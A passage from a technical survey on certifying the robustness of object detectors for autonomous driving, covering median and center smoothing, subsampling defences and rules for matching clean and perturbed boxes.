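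Exact proof is limited by the number of inputs that can vary as well as by the number of parameters. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of them allowed only one pixel to change. The competition report lists only two effective inputs for a second YOLO benchmark, and four tools solved all 39 of its problems, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. Proofs become much harder when every point in a LiDAR scan can move, because many inputs then vary at once.

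Exact tools can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though none did so on the small YOLO network. Some developers of exact tools have also turned to sampling. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a sampling-based method in the tool NNV that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

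### Patches that hide objects

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) gives image detectors a guarantee against patch attacks by changing the pipeline around the network, without analysing the network's internals. In a patch attack, the attacker may change every pixel within one patch of the image, for example by putting a printed sticker on a car, but nothing outside it.

The method draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blanking out a different side each time. If the line misses the patch, one of these runs blanks out the whole patch. The detector then uses only pixels that the attacker couldn't change, so its output is known in advance. To certify the object, the method checks that, for every possible patch position, the detector still puts a box on the object in at least one of these patch-free images.

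The pipeline combines the boxes from all the masked images with those from the original image and removes boxes that largely repeat another. This weakens the overlap that it can certify. A box from a masked image may cover only the visible part of the object. The pipeline may also discard that box in favour of a larger one from the original image, whose size the attacker can influence. The certificate therefore bounds the share of the object that a box covers, instead of the IoU:

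$$\frac{\mathrm{area}(b \cap t)}{\mathrm{area}(t)}$$

A certificate that guarantees only coverage can show that an object won't go unnoticed, but a planner can't use it to decide how much room to leave. A box around the entire image covers 100% of every object in it. A box centred on a car, but twice as long and twice as wide, also covers all of the car, yet its IoU is only 0.25.

### Invented objects

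An existence guarantee doesn't limit extra boxes, so ruling out invented objects takes a separate specification. Liu and colleagues call the failure "false appearance". The requirement is that every reported box has a real object behind it:

$$\text{for every } b \in N(F(x)) \text{ there is a true box } t \text{ with } \mathrm{IoU}(b,t) \ge \tau$$

A detector that reports nothing meets this requirement, so neither specification can replace the other. They also conflict, because raising the score threshold removes false boxes but makes it easier for a perturbation to hide a real object.

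The requirement on invented objects is often harder to certify because every one of the 25,200 candidates must either stay below the score threshold or stay on a real object, whereas one good candidate is enough to show that a car stays detected. Liu and colleagues propose checking each candidate that could pass the threshold, ignoring the chance that NMS would delete it. This is safe, but it can reject a detector whose false candidates would never reach the final output.

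This version was tested on ten images with three kinds of noise. It certified 92.3% of the robust detections under uniform and Gaussian noise and 85.7% under noise that changes isolated pixels. It gave no wrong certificates. The sample was very small, since certifying 12 out of 13 robust detections would give 92.3%.

The two specifications together still allow some false reports. NMS usually compares only boxes of the same class, so a detector can report both a car and a truck where there is only a car. Both specifications hold, because the car is detected and the truck box overlaps a real object. Liu and colleagues define a third failure, in which a reported box overlaps a real object but has the wrong class.

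On the road there are no true boxes, so the specification has to use the clean output. It could require every perturbed box to overlap some clean box, so that no new boxes appear. This allows any false box already in the clean output, and it can also reject a correct detection. If a real but distant car scores 0.49 on the clean scan, and noise raises the score to 0.51, just above the reporting threshold, the car appears as a new box and the certificate fails. One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that a new box counts as a failure only if its clean score was well below the reporting threshold.

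For LiDAR, the perturbation set must also limit how many points an attacker can add. Suppose the detector has to find every car that returns at least ten points. On an open road, the pulses that hit a distant car would have returned nothing if it weren't there, so an attacker who can add ten points anywhere can exactly reproduce the scan of a real car. The detector must give the same output for identical scans, so it will either miss the real car or report one that isn't there. A guarantee against both errors is possible only if the attacker can add fewer points than the minimum at which the detector has to report a car.

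## How does median smoothing bound the numbers of a box?

A worst-case IoU can only be as tight as the coordinate intervals used to compute it. For a full-size 3D detector, the main way to get these intervals is the median smoothing of Chiang and colleagues, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of the input and takes the median of each box number. The method works with any detector because it uses only the detector's outputs.

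Let *f(x)* be one number that the base detector outputs for the scan *x*, such as the distance to the centre of the car ahead. Let *G* be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every coordinate of every point. We assume for now that the detector outputs exactly one box for this car on each noisy scan. The outputs *f(x + G)* then form a distribution, which smoothing has to reduce to a single value.

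### Why the average gives weak bounds

The obvious choice is the average, *g(x)*, and researchers still use it. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), for example, averages predicted paths. If *f* always lies between *l* and *u*, and the perturbation has size ε in the ℓ2 norm, the standard bound on the new average is

$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big) \;\le\; g(x') \;\le\; l+(u-l)\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big), \qquad s=\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}$$

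Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *z*, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84.

Suppose the car can be anywhere from 0 to 70 m away, and every noisy run puts it between 34.95 and 35.05 m. The average is 35 m, so *s* is 0.5. For a perturbation of one noise standard deviation, the bounds are 70 × 0.16 and 70 × 0.84, or about 11 and 59 m. These bounds are too wide to be useful, even though the runs differ by at most 10 cm.

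The formula uses only the average, so its bounds must also hold for very different detectors with the same average. A detector that gave 0 m on half of the noisy scans and 70 m on the other half would also average 35 m, and a perturbation of size σ could move that average to 11 or 59 m. The median's bounds depend on how closely the runs agree, and for the original detector they are no wider than 34.95 to 35.05 m.

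### The lemma and its proof

Let *m(x)* be the median of *f(x + G)*, and let *q*<sub>p</sub> be its *p*-quantile, the value that a share *p* of the noisy outputs do not exceed. The lemma of Chiang and colleagues, applied to the median, is

$$q_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)} \;\le\; m(x') \;\le\; q_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)} \qquad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

We can estimate both quantiles from the unperturbed scan, without knowing the perturbation. For ε = 0.5σ they are the 31st and 69th percentiles, for ε = σ the 16th and 84th, and for ε = 2σ the 2nd and 98th.

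The proof starts with a fact about Gaussian noise. Take any set *A* of scans, and suppose that a noisy copy of *x* lands in *A* with probability *p*. If we add the noise to *x′* instead, the probability may fall, and we need to know how far. At a scan *z*, the ratio of the new noise density to the old one is

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad \delta = x'-x$$

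This ratio depends only on how far *z* lies in the direction of the perturbation. The set that loses the most probability contains the scans with the lowest ratios, which is everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Along that one direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve. The boundary lies at σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*, and a perturbation of size ε brings the starting point closer to it by ε. The probability of landing in *A* is therefore still at least

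$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Let *A* be the set of scans on which *f* is at most the upper quantile, *q* at Φ(ε/σ). A noisy copy of *x* falls in *A* with probability at least Φ(ε/σ), so a noisy copy of *x′* falls in *A* with probability at least Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ) = Φ(0) = 1/2. At least half of the outputs on noisy copies of *x′* are therefore at most the upper quantile, so their median is too. The lower bound follows in the same way from the set of scans on which *f* is at least the lower quantile.

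The argument assumes nothing about *f*, so it works for any network, but the bound is pessimistic because it has to allow for a detector whose errors all lie behind one flat boundary and a perturbation that moves the input directly toward that boundary. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their own smoothed image detector, its recall (the share of objects it found) fell by only 1.1%, and they conclude that the bound is probably quite loose. They may be right, but the attack used only five noisy samples to estimate each step, and a stronger attack might reduce recall further.

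### Estimating the quantiles from samples

We can't compute the quantiles of a neural network's output exactly, so we run the detector on *n* noisy scans and sort the results from lowest to highest, *K*₁ to *K*<sub>n</sub>. The upper bound should be a sorted value that almost certainly lies at or above the true quantile.

For a continuous output, each run falls below the true *p*-quantile with probability *p*. The value *K*<sub>j</sub> is high enough if fewer than *j* runs fall below it, which happens with probability

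$$\Pr[K_j \ge q_p] = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

We choose the smallest *j* for which this reaches the desired confidence. With 1,000 runs, ε = σ and 99.9% confidence, *j* is about 877, so the upper bound is a little above the 84th percentile of the sample. The lower bound is the 124th value.

The sum printed in the paper runs from 1 to *j* instead of from 0 to *j* − 1. This matters most for the highest of the *n* values, which would count as an upper bound on practically any quantile under the printed version. An implementation should use the sum above.

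The number of runs limits the size of the perturbation. Even the highest of 1,000 values is a valid bound at 99.9% confidence only if

$$1-p^{1000}\ge 0.999, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \le 0.9931$$

Since *p* is Φ(ε/σ), ε can be at most about 2.46σ. Beyond that, the method gives no finite bound, however well the runs agree. With 100,000 runs the limit is 3.81σ, so a hundred times as many runs raises the limit by about 55%. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) reports a similar pattern for image classifiers, where cutting the number of samples by a factor of ten or a hundred commonly reduced the certified radius by only about 20%.

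The lemma bounds the exact median on the perturbed scan, but the car would estimate that median from a finite number of runs. With 1,000 runs, the estimate is below the true 55% quantile with more than 99.9% probability. We can account for this error by replacing Φ(ε/σ) with Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + ε/σ), which is equivalent to increasing ε by about 0.13σ.

### What the budget buys in a point cloud

If an attacker moves *k* points by a distance *d* each, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is *d*√*k*. Moving 100 points by 1 cm each gives a perturbation of 0.1 m. With noise of σ = 0.1 m, this is one standard deviation, so the bounds are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

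Moving 400 points by 5 cm each is a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 m, or ten standard deviations of the noise. To certify this with the same noise, we would need nearly 10²⁴ runs of the detector. With 1,000 runs, we can certify perturbations up to 2.46σ, or about 25 cm, which covers 24 points moving 5 cm each or about 600 points moving 1 cm each.

More noise would raise the limit, but the base detector still has to find the car in the noisy scans. Certifying a 1 m perturbation with 1,000 runs would require a σ of about 41 cm. That much noise would typically move each point by about 70 cm, and the car is less than 2 m wide. Even at σ = 10 cm, the noise moves many points into a different 16 cm square of PointPillars' grid.

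The noise doesn't have to be the same for every input. In COMMIT, Huang and colleagues use one noise level for the camera image and another for the point cloud, and replace ε/σ in the lemma with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_{\text{image}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}+\frac{\epsilon_{\text{points}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{points}}^2}}$$

A change of one standard deviation in each sensor therefore counts as 1.41 in total. The same rescaling would allow more noise along each laser beam than across it, which would suit errors in measured distance.

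### Seven numbers at once

A box needs seven lower bounds and seven upper bounds, and all 14 must hold at the same time. The simplest method is to divide the allowed failure probability by 14. For a joint confidence of 99.9%, each bound is then allowed a failure probability of about 0.00007 instead of 0.001. This slightly lowers the limit for 1,000 runs, from 2.46σ to 2.35σ. All seven numbers use the same runs.

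A bigger problem is that the seven medians can come from different runs and form a box that the detector never predicted. Chiang and colleagues note that a median, unlike an average, is always a value that the base detector can output, but this is guaranteed only for each number separately.

Suppose a third of the runs correctly output a car's box as 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, with a heading of 0°. Another third output the same box with its length and width swapped, as 1.8 m long and 4.5 m wide at 90°. The rest output a wrong box, 1.6 m square at 45°. The median length and width are both 1.8 m, and the median heading is 45°. No run output a box with these values, and its footprint has an IoU of only 0.35 with the car's, although two thirds of the runs were exactly right.

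The lemma still holds for this box, but it only guarantees that the smoothed numbers are stable, and here they are wrong. Converting every box to the same convention before taking medians, such as always calling the longer side the length, would prevent this failure.

### Heading

A median requires values ordered from low to high, but angles on a circle have no such order, so the method has to cut the circle somewhere. Huang and colleagues treat heading as an ordinary number between 0 and 2π, which puts the cut at 0°.

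If a car's heading is close to the cut, half of the runs might give 1° and the other half 359°. The bounds on the median are then 1° and 359°, which is nearly the whole circle. If 0° means straight ahead, this affects exactly the cars that drive in the same direction as the detector's own car. (An average would be even worse, since it comes out at 180°.)

The cut works better opposite the expected heading, but it must not depend on the scan, because the lemma compares the same function *f* on the clean and the perturbed scan. If the detector chose the cut from its own first prediction, a perturbation could move the cut. Taking the expected heading from the lane direction on a map would be safe.

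Reversed boxes are harder to deal with. Suppose that 60% of the runs give a parked car's heading as about 0° and 40% give about 180°, and that the circle of angles is cut at neither heading. The median is 0°, but the upper bound jumps to 180° once Φ(ε/σ) exceeds 0.6, at ε = 0.25σ. With σ = 0.1 m, moving a single point by 2.5 cm is enough to reach that limit. With 1,000 runs at 99.9% confidence, sampling error lowers the limit to about 0.13σ.

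This also ruins the IoU certificate, because the interval from 0° to 180° contains 90°, where our car's IoU can't exceed about 0.25. But reversing a box doesn't change its IoU, so an IoU certificate can record each heading as an angle between 0° and 180°, which treats a car and its reverse as identical. This removes the reversals but not the cut. A vote among the runs can then decide separately which end is the front. The vote holds only up to the same 0.25σ, but that limit no longer affects the bounds on the rest of the box.

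### Added and deleted points

Gaussian noise moves points but never adds or removes them. If a scan has 10,000 points, so does every noisy copy, and if an attacker adds one point, every noisy copy has 10,001. The two sets of noisy scans have no scan in common, so even if the detector gives the same output on every scan in the first set, we can't infer anything about its output on the second.

Replacing a point is nearly as bad. *PointCert* converts an ℓ2 radius into a number of points by dividing the squared radius by the square of the farthest distance a point can move. In a scene 70 m across, a radius of 25 cm doesn't cover even one point that can move anywhere in it.

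*PointGuard*, by Liu and colleagues, replaces the noise with random subsampling. It picks a small random subset of the points, classifies the object from that subset alone, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If the subset is small, it will usually miss the few points the attacker changed. On a standard set of object models with 2,048 points each, the method used subsets of 16 points and certified 69.7% of objects against an attacker who could modify any 30 points, while Gaussian smoothing certified none.

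Liu and colleagues certify class labels, but the same idea gives bounds on a median. What follows is a derivation, not a published result. Let the scan have *n* points, let each run keep *k* of them at random, and suppose that the attacker modifies *r* points. The probability that a run keeps none of the modified points is

$$a=\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Runs that keep only unmodified points are equally likely on the clean and on the perturbed scan, and give the same outputs. The two distributions of outputs can therefore differ only in the remaining share, 1 − *a*. If a share *p* of the clean outputs is at most some value, then at least *p* − (1 − *a*) of the perturbed outputs are too. The perturbed median is at most this value if that share is at least one half, so

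$$q_{\,a-1/2} \;\le\; m(x') \;\le\; q_{\,3/2-a}$$

When 10 of 10,000 points are modified and 500 are kept, *a* is close to 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The bounds are the quantiles at about 0.10 and 0.90.

The formulas differ slightly for added and deleted points. If the attacker adds *r* points, the upper quantile is 1/(2*b*), where *b* is the probability that a run on the larger scan keeps none of them. If the attacker deletes *r* points, the upper quantile is 1 − *a*/2. In both cases, the lower quantile is one minus the upper quantile. These formulas match the conditions that Liu and colleagues prove for a two-class classifier, if the classes are "at most this value" and "above it".

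| Change to the scan | Quantiles for 10 points | Most points with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | 0.10 and 0.90 | 13 |
| Added | 0.17 and 0.83 | 13 |
| Deleted | 0.30 and 0.70 | 83 |

The last column assumes 99.9% confidence for each bound. The order-statistic calculation stays the same because it doesn't depend on the source of the randomness.

These limits depend almost entirely on the fraction of points each run keeps. A 180,000-point scan with 5% kept would tolerate the same 13 modified points, and an attacker could put all 13 on one car. Keeping 1% would raise the number to about 68. But a car with 100 points would have only five left on average at 5%, and one at 1%. Probably no detector could place a box accurately from five points, so subsampling probably suits nearby cars with thousands of points much better than distant ones. A detector would also need training on subsampled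 clouds, which Liu and colleagues found helps a classifier a lot.

### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* avoids several of these problems by smoothing the box as a whole. Using a distance between boxes such as 1 − IoU, it returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy boxes.

The certificate comes from the triangle inequality. Let *R* be a radius such that, on every perturbed scan, more than half of the noisy boxes lie within *R* of the clean smoothed box. The ball of radius *R* around the clean smoothed box then holds more than half of the noisy boxes, so the smallest ball that holds at least half of them has a radius of at most *R*. The two balls must share a noisy box, because one holds more than half and the other at least half. Both centres are within *R* of that shared box, so they are within 2*R* of each other.

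Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so the method instead takes the noisy output with the smallest median distance to all the others. This loosens the guaranteed bound from 2*R* to 3*R*, but the smoothed box is always one that the detector predicted. With 1 − IoU as the distance, the circle of heading angles doesn't have to be cut at any point, and boxes that differ only by a 180° turn count as identical.

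The factor of three makes center smoothing's guarantee much weaker. If the noisy footprints of our car are off by up to 10 cm along each axis and 2° in heading, as in the earlier example, the worst IoU is 0.857, so *R* can be as large as 0.143. Center smoothing then guarantees an IoU of only 1 − 3 × 0.143, or 0.57. Median smoothing would give intervals no wider than these errors, so with an exact calculation it could guarantee 0.857. With COMMIT's looser formula and no splitting, its guarantee would be about as weak as center smoothing's.

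In the face-detection test, the method used 5,000 samples to find the smoothed box and 10,000 more to certify it. For perturbations of 2σ, the median certified distance over 50 images stayed below 0.2. A perturbation of 2σ is close to the largest the test could handle, because it requires the 0.983 quantile and the method adds a general safety margin of 0.016, which brings the quantile close to its maximum of 1. An exact order-statistic calculation like the one for the median would raise the limit to about 3.1σ with the same samples.

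### Newer methods for regression

Since 2024, researchers have returned to the average and tried to improve it. In *RS-Reg*, Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) certify averages of bounded outputs and point out that a single outlier can drastically shift an average. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues therefore discard a fraction α of the values at each end before averaging the rest. The result is the ordinary average when α = 0 and approaches the median as α approaches one half.

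If each noisy run has a 90% chance of giving an acceptable value, the average of 50 runs is guaranteed to be acceptable with a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, because a single extreme value could make it unacceptable. Discarding the ten lowest and ten highest values before averaging raises this guaranteed probability to 99%.

Their certificate is weaker than the median lemma. It guarantees that, on every perturbed input, each output separately is acceptable with some chosen probability, such as 0.8 or 0.9. If each of the seven numbers of a box is acceptable with probability 0.9, the probability that all seven are acceptable at once may be as low as 0.3.

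Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, keep the full average but also measure how much the noisy outputs vary. If their variance is *C*, the average can change by at most

$$\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{e^{\epsilon^2/\sigma^2}-1}$$

For a car whose noisy distances have a standard deviation of 10 cm, a perturbation of σ moves the average by at most 13 cm. This is much tighter than bounds of 11 and 59 m, and close to the 10 cm that the median lemma gives for bell-shaped outputs. At 2σ, however, the formula gives 73 cm and the median lemma gives 20 cm. Outliers also still loosen the formula's bound. If one run in 1,000 puts the car 35 m from the others, the bound at σ rises from 13 cm to about 1.5 m, while the median's bounds hardly change.

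Zhang and Frank tighten the bound further by measuring how steeply the average changes with the input. They tested this on a network that predicts the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, with a tolerance of 10°. The average certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing. Their method treats the angle as an ordinary number, so a car's heading would still need a cut where the angle wraps around. The comparison also doesn't show whether the method would beat the median lemma, which gives a stronger guarantee than α-smoothing.

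The statistical guarantee is also weaker. The order-statistic bound is exact for any number of runs, but the estimates of variance and slope rely on an approximation that is accurate only for large samples. In a check on 100 digits, an attack found a failure inside the certified radius for two of them. Zhang and Frank expected a few such errors at their confidence level, but that error rate would be far too high for a car.

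### The certificate belongs to the smoothed detector

These bounds apply only to the smoothed detector. The base detector could place the car 30 m away on the perturbed scan, and the lemma would still hold, because its output on a single scan does not affect the distribution of noisy outputs. If a manufacturer certifies the smoothed detector but installs the base detector, the certificate does not cover the product.

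The smoothed detector is usually less accurate. The image detector that Chiang and colleagues used had an average precision of 48.7% before smoothing. In their best configuration, it had 32.0% after smoothing, but only 9.5% without a separate network that removed most of the noise from each image before detection. Such a network doesn't weaken the certificate, because it counts as part of *f* in the lemma.

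Smoothing is also slow. With 1,000 runs per scan and ten scans a second, a car would have to run its detector 10,000 times a second. *LipSSD* notes that this makes smoothing hard to use where detection has to be fast.

A theorem in *RS-Reg* suggests an option that takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The car runs the detector once per scan, on a noisy copy, and only certification needs many runs. If at least 99.9% of noisy runs on the clean scan give an acceptable value, then after any perturbation of that scan of size up to σ, a single noisy run gives an acceptable value with probability at least Φ(3.09 − 1), or about 98%.

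## How are clean and perturbed sets of boxes matched?

Median smoothing compares a quantity's value on the clean scan with its value on a perturbed scan. The comparison is clear if the detector reports exactly one box for the car, but real detectors report lists of boxes, so a certificate needs a rule for matching boxes between the two scans. *LipSSD* gives matching as one reason guarantees are hard to obtain for detectors.

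Suppose a detector reports three cars in order of distance. A perturbation adds a false box 5 m ahead and leaves the other boxes exactly where they were:

| Place in the list | Clean scan | Perturbed scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 5 m |
| 2 | 20 m | 10 m |
| 3 | 30 m | 20 m |
| 4 | – | 30 m |

If we compare the lists row by row, the first car seems to have moved 5 m and the other two 10 m each, although none of them moved.

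Other kinds of guarantee face the same problem. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) add margins to boxes so that the average error on new images stays below a chosen level. They call the choice of metric for matching predictions with true boxes "crucial".

### Letting any box match

The simplest rule ignores the order of the list. It accepts a clean box *a* if at least one box *b* in the perturbed list *B* is close enough to it:

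$$\text{for every } a \in A \text{ there is a } b \in B \text{ with } \mathrm{IoU}(a,b) \ge \tau$$

This gives the right answer for the three cars, but, as with existence guarantees, a low threshold lets one box count for two objects. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 m wide, stand side by side, 50 cm apart. A single box around both is 4.1 m wide and has an IoU of 0.44 with each. With a threshold of 0.4, both cars pass, although the planner receives one very wide vehicle.

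Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues (2026) call this one-to-many matching in *Redefining Instance Matching*. They consider it appropriate when the boundaries between objects are unclear, as in a dense cluster of cells. It is less suitable for traffic, where two parked cars can move independently.

A similar choice arises in *TrajRS* (2026), which certifies predictions of where pedestrians will walk, because its predictors output several possible paths. One of its certificates requires only the best predicted path to stay close to the true one, and the other requires every predicted path to stay close.

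It also suggests a way to avoid aligning lists. Each noisy run either passes or fails a test, and the test can use any matching rule. By the Gaussian argument behind the median lemma, if 99% of noisy runs pass on the clean scan, at least 91% pass on any scan perturbed by up to one noise standard deviation. But this doesn't combine the runs into one list of boxes that a planner could use. In *TrajRS* the test also needs the true path, so a vehicle couldn't run it on the road.

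### Pairing the boxes one to one

A stricter rule lets each box have at most one partner, so a box around two cars can count for only one of them. The rule chooses the pairing with the smallest total mismatch, such as the sum of the distances between centres. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.

However, the best pairing can change abruptly. Suppose three cars are parked along a kerb at 0, 6 and 12 m. On the perturbed scan, the detector misses the first car and reports a false one at 18 m, so its boxes are at 6, 12 and 18 m. Two pairings have the same total distance of 18 m. One matches the second and third cars to the boxes at their own positions and the missed car to the false box. The other matches each car to the next box along the kerb. If the box at 6 m shifts 1 cm sideways, the second pairing has the shorter total distance, and all three cars seem to have moved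 6 m.

In *DN-DETR*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe this instability in DETR, a family of detectors that uses the Hungarian algorithm during training. A small change in the matching costs can greatly change the pairing, so the network keeps getting different targets for the same prediction. They added a training task that bypasses the matching, and the detector reached comparable accuracy in half the training time.

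Poor predictions early in training make the problem worse, but a certificate usually deals with boxes that have hardly moved. If the lists have the same length, every box stays within a distance *r* of its clean position, and the clean centres are more than 2*r* apart, the best pairing is always the right one, because each box is at most *r* from its right partner and more than *r* from any other.

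When boxes can be missing or extra, the distance counted for each pair needs a cap. With a cap of 2 m, the first pairing of the parked cars totals 2 m and the second totals 6 m, so a centimetre no longer matters. Using 1 − IoU as the distance has the same effect, because it equals 1 for any two boxes that don't overlap, however far apart they are.

Even then, two pairings can be almost equally good. Suppose two pedestrians of the same size stand with their boxes touching, and the perturbed scan yields only one box, halfway between them. Its IoU with each is 1/3. If that box shifts a millimetre toward either pedestrian, the pairing counts that pedestrian as detected and the other as missed.

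### Why an IoU above 0.5 makes the match unique

A high enough IoU threshold prevents such ties. *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) proves this for image segments that don't overlap, and the proof also works for boxes. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be clean boxes that don't overlap, and let *b* be any perturbed box. The union of *b* with another box is at least as large as *b*, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b,a_1)+\mathrm{IoU}(b,a_2) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{vol}(b\cap a_1)+\mathrm{vol}(b\cap a_2)}{\mathrm{vol}(b)} \;\le\; 1$$

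The last step holds because the two intersections are separate parts of *b*. The two IoUs add up to at most 1, so they can't both be above 0.5.

With a threshold above 0.5, each perturbed box therefore has at most one possible partner, so matching requires no optimisation. Even under the simple rule that lets any box match, each object then gets a different box.

The condition that clean boxes don't overlap is easier to meet in 3D than in images, where the boxes of two cars overlap whenever one car is partly behind the other. Predicted boxes sometimes overlap in 3D even though real cars don't. If two clean boxes share a volume *v*, the sum of their IoUs with a perturbed box *b* can be as high as 1 + *v*/vol(*b*). If *v* is 10% of *b*'s volume, a threshold of 0.55 is enough to ensure that at most one clean box matches *b*.

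A threshold of 0.5 excludes some genuine matches. *Panoptic Segmentation* matched pairs of annotations of the same images without a threshold, and fewer than 16% of the matches had an IoU below 0.5. Großkopf and colleagues point out that such matches are more common when objects are small or crowded. Pedestrians are often both, and a shift of 30 cm is enough to reduce a pedestrian's IoU to 0.5.

The theorem allows two perturbed boxes to match the same car. If one box is 1.4 m too far forward and another is 1.4 m too far back, each has an IoU of 0.53 with a 4.5 m long car. Their IoU with each other is only 0.23, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) with a threshold of 0.4 keeps both.

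A higher matching threshold solves this too. If two boxes each have an IoU above τ with the same car, the triangle inequality for 1 − IoU implies that their IoU with each other is above 2τ − 1. At τ = 0.7 this bound is 0.4, so NMS with a threshold of 0.4 would delete one of the boxes if both have the same class.

Some boxes may have no match, and the theorem doesn't identify the cause. If a car's box slides forward by 1.6 m, its IoU with the clean box is 0.48, which is too low for a match. This counts as one missing car and one extra car, the same result as if the new box were in another street.

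### Measuring the distance between whole lists

Researchers who track aircraft and other targets by radar often compare whole sets of objects with a single distance. A common one is OSPA, short for "optimal sub-pattern assignment". It pairs the objects as cheaply as possible, caps the cost of each pair at *c*, charges *c* for each surplus object, and averages. For sets *X* and *Y* with *m* and *n* objects, where *m* is no larger than *n*, the formula is

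$$\mathrm{OSPA}(X,Y)=\left[\frac{1}{n}\left(\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min\big(d(x_i,y_{\pi(i)}),c\big)^p+c^p(n-m)\right)\right]^{1/p}$$

Here π runs over the possible pairings, and a larger exponent *p* gives more weight to large errors. For boxes, *d* can be 1 − IoU. *TGOSPA Metric Parameters Selection and Evaluation for Visual Multi-object Tracking* (2024) notes that a cap of 1 then works without further tuning. *JRDB* (2019), a benchmark for robots that move among people, uses a version of OSPA to score 3D boxes.

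One advantage is that OSPA needs no IoU threshold. Nguyen, Rezatofighi and colleagues (2020), in *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?*, show how much a threshold can matter with four imaginary detectors and five people. The last column gives the OSPA distance for *p* = 1, where lower is better:

| Detector | People found | IoU for each | OSPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
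| B | 4 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| D | 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A and B are equally good at an IoU threshold of 0.5. C becomes the best detector just above 0.8, and D becomes the best just below 0.3.

OSPA has faults of its own, which Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016) describe in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*. On an empty road, one false car and ten false cars both give a distance of 1. If a detector finds two of three cars perfectly and misses the third, the distance is 1/3. If it also reports a false car elsewhere, the distance is still 1/3, because OSPA pairs the missed car with the false one.

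Their alternative, GOSPA, doesn't average, and it charges half of *c*<sup>p</sup> for every missed or false object. If γ is the set of pairs, and it leaves *M* missed and *F* false objects without a partner, the formula is

$$\mathrm{GOSPA}(X,Y)^p=\min_{\gamma}\Big[\frac{c^p}{2}\,(M+F)+\sum_{\text{pairs }(x,y)\text{ in }\gamma}d(x,y)^p\Big]$$

With *p* = 1 and a cap of 1, the missed car now costs 0.5, and the missed and invented cars together cost 1.

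A certificate that keeps this distance below 0.5 is strong, because it guarantees that no box is missing or extra and that every box keeps an IoU above 0.5 with its partner. But the limit applies to the total over all objects. With ten cars, the average of 1 − IoU has to stay below 0.05, so each box can be off by only about 12 cm lengthwise. A limit of 0.6 would allow the detector to miss a pedestrian if the other boxes are accurate.

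A very large *p* avoids this trade-off. As *p* approaches infinity, the distance approaches the largest error in the best pairing, or 1 if any box is missing or extra. A maximum distance of 0.3 then requires a complete one-to-one pairing in which every pair has an IoU of at least 0.7.

Set distances such as GOSPA could in principle also be used to smooth a whole list of boxes, because the proofs in *Center Smoothing* require only that the distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The guarantee in *Center Smoothing* is three times as wide as the spread of the noisy outputs, so certifying a distance below 0.5 requires a spread below about 0.17. With three cars, that allows a lengthwise error of about 13 cm in each box. Noisy runs with a missing or extra box would also have to be rare.

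### Fixed slots

Median smoothing needs a list of numbers that always has the same length and order. Chiang and colleagues create one by giving every box a fixed slot:

1. They sort the boxes into bins by class and by position, using a 3 by 3 grid over the image.
2. Within each bin, they order the boxes by confidence score or by location.
3. They fill the unused slots with infinity, so that each slot has a value in every run.

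They then smooth every number in every slot separately. If most noisy runs leave a slot empty, its median is infinite and the smoothed detector reports no box there. If the median is finite but the upper bound is infinite, a perturbation might make the box disappear. A slot is certain to stay empty only if its lower bound is infinite.

Binning limits the effect of an unstable box to its own bin. In the example with three cars, suppose the false box at 5 m appears in 20% of the noisy runs. Without bins, the medians are still 10, 20 and 30 m. But for a perturbation of one noise standard deviation, the lower bounds are the 16th percentiles, which are 5, 10 and 20 m. No car gets a useful certificate, and the fourth slot can't be certified as empty. If the false box falls into a different bin from the cars, it doesn't affect their bounds. Similarly, binning by class prevents a dog detected in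 only some runs from affecting the bounds for the cars.

### Certified recall, precision and average precision

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported boxes that are right. Chiang and colleagues define certified versions of both:

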